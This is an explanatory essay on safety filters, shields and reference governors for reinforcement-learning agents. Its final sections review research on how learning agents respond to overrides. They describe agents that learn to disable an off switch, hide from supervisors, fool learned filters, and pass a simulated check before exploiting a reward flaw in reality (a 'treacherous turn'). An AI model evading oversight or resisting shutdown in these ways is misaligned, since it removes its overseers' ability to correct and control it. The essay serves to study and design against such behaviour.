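A finite list of actions suits a robot that can go forward or back, but a car can choose any acceleration within a range. A projection filter finds the safe action nearest to the proposal. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, filters based on *control barrier functions* can do this smoothly and with minimal changes. In discrete time, a common version solves the following problem at every step:

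minimise (a − aₚ)²

subject to h(f(s, a)) ≥ (1 − η) h(s)

The proposer's action is aₚ, and the filter executes a, chosen from the actions the machine can perform. The current state is s, and f(s, a) is the next state according to the model. The barrier function h measures the remaining safety margin, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The number η, greater than 0 and at most 1, is the largest fraction of the margin that the system may use up in one step. If h(s) is at least zero, the constraint keeps h at least zero in the next state, so the system never leaves the safe set.

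The car from the Simplex example was 17 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second. It could brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its proposer wanted to accelerate at 2. A natural barrier function is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2b) = 17 − 10²/10 = 7 metres

After half a second at acceleration a, the car has a speed of 10 + 0.5a and is 12 − 0.125a metres from the wall. Its margin is then

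h(f(s, a)) = 2 − 1.125a − 0.025a²

The proposal, a = 2, would give a margin of −0.35 metres, the same shortfall as in the Simplex test. With η = 0.5, the filter must preserve at least half the margin, or 3.5 metres. The nearest acceleration that does so is about −1.38, so the car brakes gently, whereas the Simplex module would have braked at full power.

With η = 1, the filter only has to keep the margin from becoming negative, and it lowers the acceleration from 2 to about 1.71. The car is then at the edge of the safe set and must brake at full power half a second later. A smaller η makes the filter's corrections gentler, but they start earlier and block some safe actions.

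The problem always has a solution in this example because full braking leaves the margin unchanged. With a poorly chosen h, such as the distance to the wall alone, there might be no solution.

### How much safe behaviour a filter allows

Safety alone is a weak test of a filter. In the warehouse, a shield that allows only "back" when the robot is in the dock is perfectly safe, but it keeps the robot from ever leaving. Schneider notes the general problem that a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule it implies, and that the strictest rule permits nothing.

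Ligatti and colleagues therefore require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the rule. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. Their theory also assumes that doing nothing obeys the rule, which is reasonable for most software but not for an aircraft in flight.

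For shields, the corresponding quality is *permissiveness*, the amount of safe behaviour that the filter allows. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the most permissive strategy as one that allows every action belonging to some winning strategy. The warehouse robot's shield has this property because it blocks only actions that could lead to a state from which bad luck might cause a fall, whatever the robot did next. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields in general are this permissive, relative to the model. If the model includes results that cannot happen in reality, the shield will still block harmless actions.

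When the shield allows no risk, a list of allowed actions for each state can be both safe and fully permissive, because any sequence of allowed actions stays in the winning region. This no longer holds when the shield allows risk up to a threshold. In the ramp example, one trip may be acceptable but a hundred may not, even though the robot is in the same hall before each one. The shield therefore has to track how much risk the robot has already taken, and it uses the budget to do this.

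Combined filters can also allow fewer actions than each would alone. Schneider shows that several stopping monitors can run together and enforce all their rules. Filters for machines are harder to combine. One filter may require a car to brake hard for a wall while another forbids hard braking because a cyclist is close behind. Each filter allows a safe action, but no action satisfies both. Engineers have to compute the recoverable set for the two rules together, so that the car slows down earlier.

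An experiment in the 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues shows that extra caution can reduce performance. A simulated drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building, with a 5% chance of the wind pushing it off course at each step. The researchers trained it without a shield and with shields that allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. The 0% shield made the drone fly around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. The other two shields let it fly between them at a slightly greater distance from the walls. With these shields, it learned faster and received a higher reward than with no shield or the 0% shield. However, lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training.

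Better knowledge of the environment can make a filter more permissive without raising the accepted risk. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each unknown probability from samples and computes a shield for the worst case within these ranges. The paper proves that this shield allows every policy that is safe in the worst case and no others. The guarantee holds in the real environment if the ranges contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen level of confidence.

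Suppose the warehouse engineers know only that the robot slides between 5% and 25% of the time. They must assume 25%, which raises the risk from stepping onto the ramp to 7.7%, so a shield with a 5% limit blocks that step. If further tests narrow the range to between 8% and 12%, the worst-case risk falls to about 1.6%, and the shield can let the robot onto the ramp.

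## Can the veto act on goals instead of single actions?

The filters described so far judge one action at a time, such as a step onto the ramp or half a second of acceleration. A filter can also judge a larger decision, such as "go to the next room", and leave the individual actions to an executor. Engineers need a description of such decisions that is precise enough to verify, and reinforcement learning already has one, called an option.

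### Skills that last several steps

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the usual notion of an action to include skills that run for a period of time. An option o has three parts:

- The *initiation set* Iₒ contains the states in which the option may start.
- The *internal policy* πₒ chooses an action in each state while the option is running.
- The *termination rule* βₒ gives the probability that the option ends when it reaches a given state.

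A learned high-level policy chooses among the options whose initiation sets contain the current state. It chooses again only when the option ends. To learn which choices are good, it estimates the value of each option o in each state s:

q(s, o) = expected value of [r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r₍d₋₁₎ + γᵈ · max q(s′, o′)]

Here d is the number of steps the option lasts, s′ is the state where it ends, and the maximum is over all options available in s′. A single action is an option that can start anywhere and always ends after one step.

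In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025), the options are hand-designed motorway manoeuvres for changing speed or lane, with safety and comfort limits built in. The learned policy selects which manoeuvre to perform and when, but it cannot create new ones.

### Managers and workers that both learn

Many hierarchical systems have no fixed part of this kind. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes a typical manager–worker method in which both levels learn. The manager sets a new subgoal, usually a position to reach, every k steps and receives the task rewards collected in between. The worker chooses the actions and gets more reward as it moves closer to the subgoal. According to the paper, the well-known methods HAC, HIRO and HRAC have no safety guarantees, because they either assume that subgoals are safe or rely on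 carefully designed rewards. Filtering the subgoals would not help much here, because nothing restricts what the worker does on the way to them.

Researchers have added safety to the training of both levels, though "safety" can mean something weaker here than in the previous sections. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) penalises options whose value is hard to predict. Its grid-world test has slippery squares that give a random reward between −15 and 15, with the same average as ordinary squares. The agent learns to avoid these squares because they are unpredictable. An option that always caused the same harm would be predictable, so only the ordinary reward could discourage it.

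*Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) uses learned subgoals only during training, to help a second policy reach distant goals under a safety constraint. The trained policy succeeded in more than 80% of simulated runs on average, with an average collision rate of 3%. This improves on earlier methods, but the 3% is a measured average rather than an upper bound.

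*Imagine to Ensure Safety* attributes the unreachable subgoals mentioned earlier, such as a safe spot behind an obstacle, to using the cost model alone. The model rated only the subgoal's position, not the route to it. The worker then had to find a long way round, the kind of task the subgoals were supposed to make unnecessary.

To fix this, the team added a second learned estimate, which predicts the total safety cost from the choice of a subgoal until the end of the episode. Training penalises the manager according to this prediction, and the penalty grows for as long as the prediction exceeds the permitted limit. The worker could also cause harm on the way to a safe and reachable subgoal, for example by accelerating too hard, so the team trained it to avoid dangerous states in short journeys simulated by a learned model of the environment.

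A verified design must handle the same two problems. A filter that checks only whether the requested destination is safe will pass goals that the executor cannot reach and goals that it can reach only by a dangerous route.

### What engineers have to prove about an option

To verify an option, engineers have to prove two things about every permitted start and every disturbance that the model allows:

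1. The system satisfies the specification at every moment while the option is running.
2. The option ends within a known time, in a known set of states, its *end set* Eₒ.

The first claim is necessary because an agent can reach a safe goal by an unsafe route. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) gives the example of a robot that carries a book to a sofa. Requiring the robot to avoid a certain region on the way is different from requiring only that it end up at the sofa.

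The second claim lets engineers chain options. If the end set of one option lies inside the initiation set of the next, the second can always start where the first stops. By induction, a chain of any length is safe if every consecutive pair of options has this property.

Suppose a delivery robot must cross rooms A, B and C to reach a charging dock. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared. A staircase begins half a metre inside room C, so the option for that room starts by bringing the robot to a halt. The robot can therefore enter room C at no more than √(2 × 1 × 0.5) = 1 metre per second. Engineers have verified these three options:

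| Option | Permitted starts | End set |
|---|---|---|
| Cross room A | Anywhere in room A, at rest | At the door to B, at up to 0.5 m/s |
| Cross room B | At the door to B, at up to 0.8 m/s | At the door to C, at up to 1.2 m/s |
| Cross room C | At the door to C, at up to 1.0 m/s | At the dock, at rest |

The robot can go from room A to room B, because it arrives at 0.5 metres per second or less and the next option accepts up to 0.8. The chain is still unsafe, even though each option is safe by itself, because the link from B to C fails. At 1.2 metres per second the robot needs 1.2² / 2 = 0.72 metres to stop, which takes it 22 centimetres over the edge of the stairs.

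Blocking the third option at the door would be too late, since the robot would still be rolling towards the stairs. The filter has to block "cross room B" before it starts, along with every other option that could end in a state where no permitted option can start. Engineers can find these options with the shield calculation, using options in place of single actions.

In this case the engineers could instead make the robot slow down before the door to C and verify that it arrives at no more than 1 metre per second. The robot would lose a little time in room B, but all three options would then form a safe chain.

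### Combining options that may fail

If disturbances are random, engineers may be able to prove only that an option succeeds with a certain probability. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) combines such guarantees for skills performed by neural networks. Each skill has to reach a target region without entering an unsafe one. The networks are learned, but a verification procedure checks a mathematical certificate for each one before use.

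The certificate is a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to every state. V is at most 1 in the starting region and at least λ in the unsafe region, where λ is greater than 1. Until the system reaches the target, V must also fall on average at every step. This means V has at most a 1/λ chance of ever climbing from 1 to λ. Because V cannot fall below zero, the system must eventually reach either the target or the unsafe region. The skill therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/λ.

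Žikelić and colleagues prove a better bound. Suppose V shrinks on average by a factor c at each step, and the system would need at least N steps to climb from 1 to λ. The probability of success is then at least

1 − cᴺ/λ

For c = 0.99 and λ = 100, with the step sizes in their experiment, this raises the guarantee from 99% to about 99.87%.

The difference matters because the guarantees multiply along a chain of skills. Twenty skills guaranteed at 99% each give only about 82% for the whole task, while twenty at 99.87% give about 97%. This calculation doesn't assume that failures are independent, because each guarantee holds from every state in the skill's starting region, wherever in that region the previous skill ended.

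The method represents a task as a graph whose points are regions and whose connections are skills. It works forward from the start, keeps the best guaranteed probability for each region, and ignores regions whose probability is already below the required level. Žikelić and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed every step. When a single network was trained for the whole journey, the agent sometimes hit a wall, and the software could not verify the network. When they divided the journey into smaller tasks, some of these also failed verification, including those on the simplest route, but the method found another route made of three verified skills.

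These proofs require the equations of motion and the probabilities of the disturbances. When these are unknown, engineers can run each skill many times and count its successes, as in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021). This gives an estimate of the success rate for starting states like those in the sample. If a different route brings the agent into a room at another angle, the skill may fail more often.

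*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) also deals with rooms of unknown structure, but it reverses the usual split. Learned policies cross the rooms, and a planner computed from a model chooses the route. Training produces a simplified model of each room, with a statistical bound on its error. In a test where an agent had to reach a distant place while avoiding moving obstacles, ordinary reinforcement learning never found a policy that got there. The combined system had a high success rate, close to the one its model predicted. However, the error bound is an average over the states the agent visits, which is weaker than a guarantee for every permitted start.

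### Shielding a whole option

A filter may also have to judge options that nobody has verified. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to estimate the probability that an option will be safe from start to finish. Because this filter is learned, it cannot give the guarantees of a verified one.

It builds on an earlier method for single actions, in which hand-written rules and sensor readings give the probability p(s, a) that action a is safe in state s. The new method defines the safety of an option as the expected product of these probabilities over all its steps:

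safety(s, o) = expected value of [p(s₀, a₀) × p(s₁, a₁) × … × p(s₍T₋₁₎, a₍T₋₁₎)]

T is the number of steps the option lasts. Suppose an option drives a car along three squares of road, with a 20% chance of a pedestrian on the third. The option's safety is 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, but checking only the first step would give 1.

Nobody has to know how the environment works to estimate this number, because it satisfies a recursive equation:

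safety(s, o) = expected value of [p(s, a) × (βₒ(s′) + (1 − βₒ(s′)) × safety(s′, o))]

If the option ends in the next state, s′, only the safety of the current step counts. If it continues, that value is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps. After each step the agent takes, the training software computes the right-hand side using the network's current estimate for s′, then moves the estimate for s towards the result. With repeated updates, the estimates at the beginning of a road come to reflect a danger at its end. Ascari and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution if options have a maximum length. The proof does not bound the error of a neural network trained on finite experience.

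The filter then multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy chooses a dangerous option, with an estimated safety of 0.1, 80% of the time, and a safer one, with an estimated safety of 0.9, the other 20%. After the correction, it chooses the dangerous option about 31% of the time. If it had originally chosen the dangerous option 99.9% of the time, it would still choose it about 99% of the time. So the method makes dangerous options less likely but vetoes only those with an estimated safety of zero, and a policy with a strong enough preference for a dangerous option can largely override it.

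Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent earned a reward for reaching a fixed destination. Half of the episodes took place at school time, when pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The agent had four options, each of which took it to the next junction in one direction. The larger map (43 by 43 squares) also had a military zone that was always forbidden. On the smaller map (23 by 23), the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, like a car that fails to brake or turn in time.

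The researchers trained each system for 500,000 steps and repeated this ten times. They tried two versions of the learned filter, one trained in advance and one trained together with the policy. The table shows how much each version reduced the total number of safety violations during training.

| Map | Compared with | Filter trained in advance | Filter trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
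| Larger | Options without protection | Almost no violations | 87% fewer |
| Larger | Options with an adjustable penalty | Almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Smaller | Options with an adjustable penalty | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Smaller | Options with a fixed penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Smaller | Single actions with a one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

The agents with the new filter also learned to reach the destination by a near-optimal route. On the larger map, the only other systems that did so consistently were the two in the table. The one-step shield had few violations there, but its agent never learned the task. On the smaller map both shielded agents learned the task, so the last row is the fairest comparison between checking options and checking actions. The one-step rules covered only the adjacent squares, which left too little room for an agent that might not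 turn when it tried to.

A large percentage reduction can still leave many violations. In the runs that Ascari and colleagues used to tune the adjustable penalty, the version they selected had about 773 violations on the larger map. An 83% reduction from that would leave about 130. The version trained in advance did much better, but it needs a separate data-collection period, which may be impractical outside a simulator. Both versions had correct rules, noise-free sensors and ready-made options, and were tested only in LogiCity.

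### Correcting a goal instead of refusing it

Options give the proposer a list of skills to choose from. Many machines instead have a controller that accepts any number as its target, such as the set speed in cruise control. Control engineers call this target a *setpoint* or reference. A *reference governor* is a filter that changes the setpoint, but not the controller, when following the setpoint would break a constraint.

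Reference governors are useful for learned proposers because they work wherever the setpoint comes from. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (Garone and Kolmanovsky, 2021) describes the governor as a safety supervisor for commands from a human operator or a higher-level planner. The controller must already be stable, in the sense that it settles at any constant setpoint.

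Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, explain the standard method. A setpoint v is admissible in state x if the system would satisfy every constraint for ever with the setpoint held at v. At each step t, the governor receives the requested setpoint r(t) and applies

v(t) = v(t − 1) + κ · (r(t) − v(t − 1))

The governor chooses the largest κ between 0 and 1 that makes v(t) admissible. With κ = 1 the request goes through unchanged, and with κ = 0 the governor keeps the previous setpoint. If the setpoint has several components, such as a position in two dimensions, a *command governor* can act as a projection filter for goals by searching in all directions for the admissible setpoint nearest to the request.

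The survey's example is a simple moving object, which we can think of as a cart. It must stay within 1 metre of its origin, its speed must not exceed 0.1 metres per second, and its acceleration must not exceed 0.1 metres per second squared. The controller commands an acceleration of

0.917 × (v − position) − 1.682 × speed

Suppose the cart is at rest at the origin and the proposer requests a position of 0.5 metres. The controller would command an acceleration of 0.917 × 0.5 = 0.46, more than four times the limit. The governor therefore applies a setpoint of 0.1 / 0.917, or about 0.11 metres. As the cart moves forward, the governor can raise the setpoint step by step until it reaches 0.5. If the proposer requests 1.5 metres, the cart will stop just short of the 1-metre limit. Garone and colleagues report that, if the request stays constant, the setpoint settles in finite time at the requested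 value or the closest feasible one.

The governor can fall back on the previous setpoint, as Black-Box Simplex does on its stored plan. That setpoint was admissible one step ago, so holding it for ever is still safe. The governor therefore always has a safe choice if it had one at the start. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (Nakano, Garone and Notomista, 2026) contrasts this guarantee with standard barrier-function filters for single actions, which may have no permitted action, as in the example of the wall and the cyclist.

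Nakano and colleagues' own governor measures how far the system is from settling at the current setpoint, and compares this with the largest distance at which no constraint can be broken. The difference is a safety margin, which limits how fast the setpoint may move. The calculation is quick, with no optimisation problem to solve at each step, but it is somewhat cautious because it combines all the constraints into one smooth function that excludes some safe setpoints.

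The safety proof doesn't guarantee that the system reaches the requested goal. Proving that requires extra assumptions, including that the admissible setpoints form a convex set, meaning the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. An obstacle in the middle of a room breaks this condition. If a proposer requests a position behind the obstacle, a governor may move the setpoint up to the obstacle and leave it there. An unreachable goal can stop the robot from making progress, but a verified governor still prevents it from crashing.

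The fallback also depends on the model. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a model estimated from data, and its state constraints hold only with a chosen probability. In *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026), the software updates the model while the system runs. A setpoint that was admissible under the old model may not be admissible under the new one, so keeping it may no longer be safe.

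### Fewer decisions to check, but less control

Suppose the delivery robot takes ten seconds to cross each room and chooses ten actions per second. A filter for actions has to make 300 checks on the way to the dock, while a filter for options makes three. The option filter can therefore spend much longer on each check, and its decisions are easier for people to understand. A rule such as "do not enter room C at night" is simple to apply to options but hard to express as a limit on wheel speeds. De Cooman and Suykens similarly note that their car's active option shows which manoeuvre it is performing.

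The proposer loses some control in return. With a short list of fixed manoeuvres, a car may be able to change its speed only in set steps. De Cooman and Suykens reduce this problem by letting the policy make separate choices for speed and steering, and by mixing fixed manoeuvres with continuous choices. In their simulations, the most flexible version performed best in varying traffic and outperformed policies that chose individual actions. Coarser control is therefore not always worse, but the result depends on how well people design the options.

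A long option also commits the robot to a decision based on old information. In the ten seconds it takes to cross a room, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* describes a proposal by Sutton and colleagues to interrupt an option whenever another would be better. This improves performance, but it can break a chain of verified options, because the proof covers the states in which an option normally ends and the robot may be interrupted in a different state. A filter should therefore allow an interruption only if a verified option can start from the robot's current state.

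Another solution is to keep an action filter running beneath the goal-level veto. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), a learned policy chooses among skills, and barrier functions enforce the safety constraints throughout each skill. With such a filter, the delivery robot could brake for a person halfway across room B. But it might then run out of time for the option and stop in the middle of the room, outside the end set in the table. Engineers would have to add that position to the end set and verify another option that can start from there.

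## How does a learning agent respond when its actions are overridden?

The safety proofs so far hold for any proposer, including one that never learns. If a proposer learns with a filter in place, the filter's interventions become part of its experience and can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner still considers the outdoor job more important. If it could disable the shutdown button, it might learn to do that instead.

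Orseau and Armstrong asked which algorithms learn as if the interruptions had not happened. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if, no matter how people interrupt it during training, its choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. The definition assumes that the reward describes the task correctly, so only the interruptions can distort what it learns.

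### A model of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the question to any difference between the proposed action and the executed one. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, rewards and a discount factor. This description assumes that the agent executes whatever its policy chooses. A *Modified-Action Markov Decision Process* adds a function

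P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without any overriding, this is simply π(a | s), the probability that the policy itself gives to the action.

Suppose a policy chooses left 50% of the time, right 30% and straight on 20%. A shield that forbids left and rescales the other probabilities makes the agent go right 60% of the time and straight on 40%. The function can depend on the whole policy, including what it would do in other states. The model therefore covers a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation before letting it act, or inspects activity inside a neural network. It also covers unwanted changes, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

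Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which a learner can gain reward by adapting to P_A:

- With an *adversarial state incentive*, it steers towards states where overriding is weaker. For example, it may hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch in advance.
- With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it shapes the policy itself so that the override does not trigger. For example, a network's inner activity may come to look harmless to an inspector, or a learner may find actions that fool a learned filter.

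An incentive in this sense is a tendency of the learning algorithm, so an agent can have one without any concept of a supervisor. The word "adversarial" also covers some harmless behaviour. For example, a car that learns to slow down early, so that its braking program does not need to intervene, is moving towards states where overriding is weaker. The same tendency is dangerous if overriding is weaker in some states because the filter has a gap there.

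Langlois and Everitt identify these incentives from diagrams that show which variables affect which. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, later redrew the main diagram because the original could suggest that the agent sees the modification before it acts. They also warn that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules governing the rest of the system do not change in response to its other rules. Engineers who revise an override after studying the agent's policy would break this condition. The convergence proofs below do not rely on the diagrams.

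### Why some algorithms ignore the override

Many algorithms learn a table of estimates q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in state s. Suppose the agent executes a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The software then moves q(s, a) towards a target, which differs between algorithms:

| Algorithm | Target for q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max q(s′, a′), over all actions a′ |
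| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ · q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ · q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent executes next |

If the software records the executed action as a, then r and s′ are the true results of a, whether the policy or the supervisor chose it. Q-learning's target adds the value of the best next action, even if the override would block that action, so P_A does not appear in the target. The override affects how often the agent tries each action, but Langlois and Everitt prove that in this case the estimates still converge to the correct values for the same environment without an override, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

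In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot does one job per episode and rewards are not discounted. Once the robot is outside, "carry" earns 1 and "shut down" earns 0. Q-learning assigns going outside a value of max(1, 0) = 1, which is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot goes out. Empirical Sarsa uses the actions that actually follow, half of which are shutdowns, so it assigns going outside a value of 0.5 and the robot stays in.

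In its update, Virtual Sarsa replaces the executed next action with one drawn from the agent's own policy, which would choose to carry the box, so it agrees with Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had earlier proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa is not, and then proposed the same change under the name Safe Sarsa.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not the present one. It compares the agent's current options by the value each would have if actually executed. The algorithm therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. It may also never converge. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the override replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. The action looks best until its probability reaches 1, and then the override makes it look worse than an alternative. The convergence proof covers only cases in which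 a consistent solution exists.

Other methods, such as evolution strategies, maximise reward directly. An evolution strategy tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those that earn the most total reward, regardless of why they did well. Because overrides affect that total, they also affect the policy the agent learns, so such methods give the agent both incentives.

### A supervisor that simulates the agent

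Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment with three states. In the first state, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task as intended or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. The agent can also abort at any point, which earns −3.

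When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks whether the agent's policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation and, if so, forces the agent to abort. The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
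|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour, for comparison | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning assigns reality a value of 3, the reward for exploiting the flaw there, so it estimates the value of choosing reality as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The agent actually averages −2.6 because the supervisor stops it every time it enters reality. Empirical Sarsa learns that reality usually ends in an abort, so the agent stays in the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Q-learning and both Sarsa algorithms started with roughly the intended behaviour because of how the software broke ties, but with more training all three moved to policies that earned less.

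The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the policy with the highest reward. Its agent completes the task honestly in the simulation, passes the check, and then exploits the flaw outside the simulation. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well during testing in order to act differently when more is at stake.

They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward. Those agents fail the check in every episode that reaches reality, which shows the supervisor that the reward function favours the wrong behaviour, and the engineers can then correct it. With the evolution strategy, the check detects no problem and the reward looks excellent. However, this advantage depends on the supervisor catching the exploit and on someone investigating the interventions. A Q-learning agent would exploit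 the flaw just as readily if nobody stopped it.

### The off switch and the whisky

Ignoring an override is not always desirable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes two small grid environments that call for opposite responses. In the first, the agent walks to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must pass a cell where it has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. It can prevent this by detouring to a button that disables the interruption, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

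In the second environment, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 points and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. If it drinks the whisky, most of its later actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to anticipate the change and avoid the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both environments. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, but they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Each algorithm either took modified actions into account in both environments or ignored them in both, and none could distinguish a supervisor's correction from damage to the agent.

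The designers can make that distinction by choosing which action the software records. Q-learning ignores the override if the software records the executed action, but the override becomes part of the environment if the software records the proposed action with the executed action's result. Krasowski and colleagues describe the second case for action replacement, where a verified action keeps its usual results and an unverified action takes on the results of its replacement. Q-learning on these records would learn to avoid the whisky. This requires the override to depend only on the state and the policy's choice in that state, so it would not work for the supervisor that runs a simulation.

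Designers can also keep the off switch out of the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop and give them system-level privileges. This would remove the button from the grid, but an agent could still avoid interruptions by staying away from places where they happen, as the warehouse robot does.

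Sometimes an agent should plan for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand. They suggest planning for interruptions may require a completely different solution.

### What the proofs require

The result for Q-learning requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, which a verified filter is designed to prevent. If the braking program always blocks acceleration near the wall, the learner never observes what would happen if it accelerated there, and its estimate of that action's value stays at its initial value. The learner may therefore keep proposing acceleration forever if that value is high, or never propose it if the value is low.

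Orseau and Armstrong deal with this problem by deliberately making some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, an interruption signal takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. On the 100th visit the agent would ignore 10% of signals, and on the 10,000th it would still ignore 1%. This may be acceptable in a simulator or for mild corrections, but not for a program that keeps a car from hitting a wall. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to a learner behind a filter that never lets a dangerous action through. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which considers several learners, also notes that the Q-learning result holds only under certain conditions on exploration.

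Langlois and Everitt's proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so an update after an override in one state can change its estimates in others. One of the experiments had only three states, and the other two used a small grid.

Orseau and Armstrong describe an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They prove that it can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, in which its average shortfall disappears over time. They present this as a counterexample to some writers' argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. No real computer could run this agent, so the proof offers no practical design, but it does show that great capability alone does not make resistance inevitable.

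### Deep networks and policy gradients

Leike and colleagues had already tested two algorithms that use neural networks. Rainbow is an elaborate version of Q-learning. A2C is a *policy-gradient* method, which directly raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. After a million training steps, A2C had learned to disable the off switch and Rainbow had not. But Rainbow left the switch alone only because the researchers had changed its code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one.

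Another common setting can remove the effect. The standard version of Rainbow adds up the rewards from several steps before it estimates the value of the rest. Those rewards depend on the actions the agent executed, so they include any loss caused by a modification. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off for their tests, but they report that with three-step sums the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. An algorithm based on Q-learning may therefore still learn to anticipate overrides.

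Leike and colleagues attributed their results to the difference between *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, and *on-policy* algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample to this explanation because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. According to Langlois and Everitt, an algorithm's response to overrides depends on the objective it approaches in the long run.

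The Q-learning result does not necessarily apply to modern policy-gradient methods. These methods usually score an action by the rewards that followed, so rewards lost to later overrides lower the score. They do not replace those rewards with the value of the best unmodified action. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The override favoured actions the policy was unlikely to choose. The evolution strategy exploited this by preferring the worse actions, and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning always proposed the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost equally between the best two actions and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the override completely nor maximised reward. Langlois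 and Everitt left a full explanation to future work.

How a learning agent responds to being overridden depends heavily on how engineers combine it with its safety filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action, together with the state and reward that followed the filtered one. The learner then treats the filter as part of its environment, so it has a reason to adapt to both present and future interventions and may come to depend on the filter. Off-policy algorithms can store either the proposed or the filtered action.

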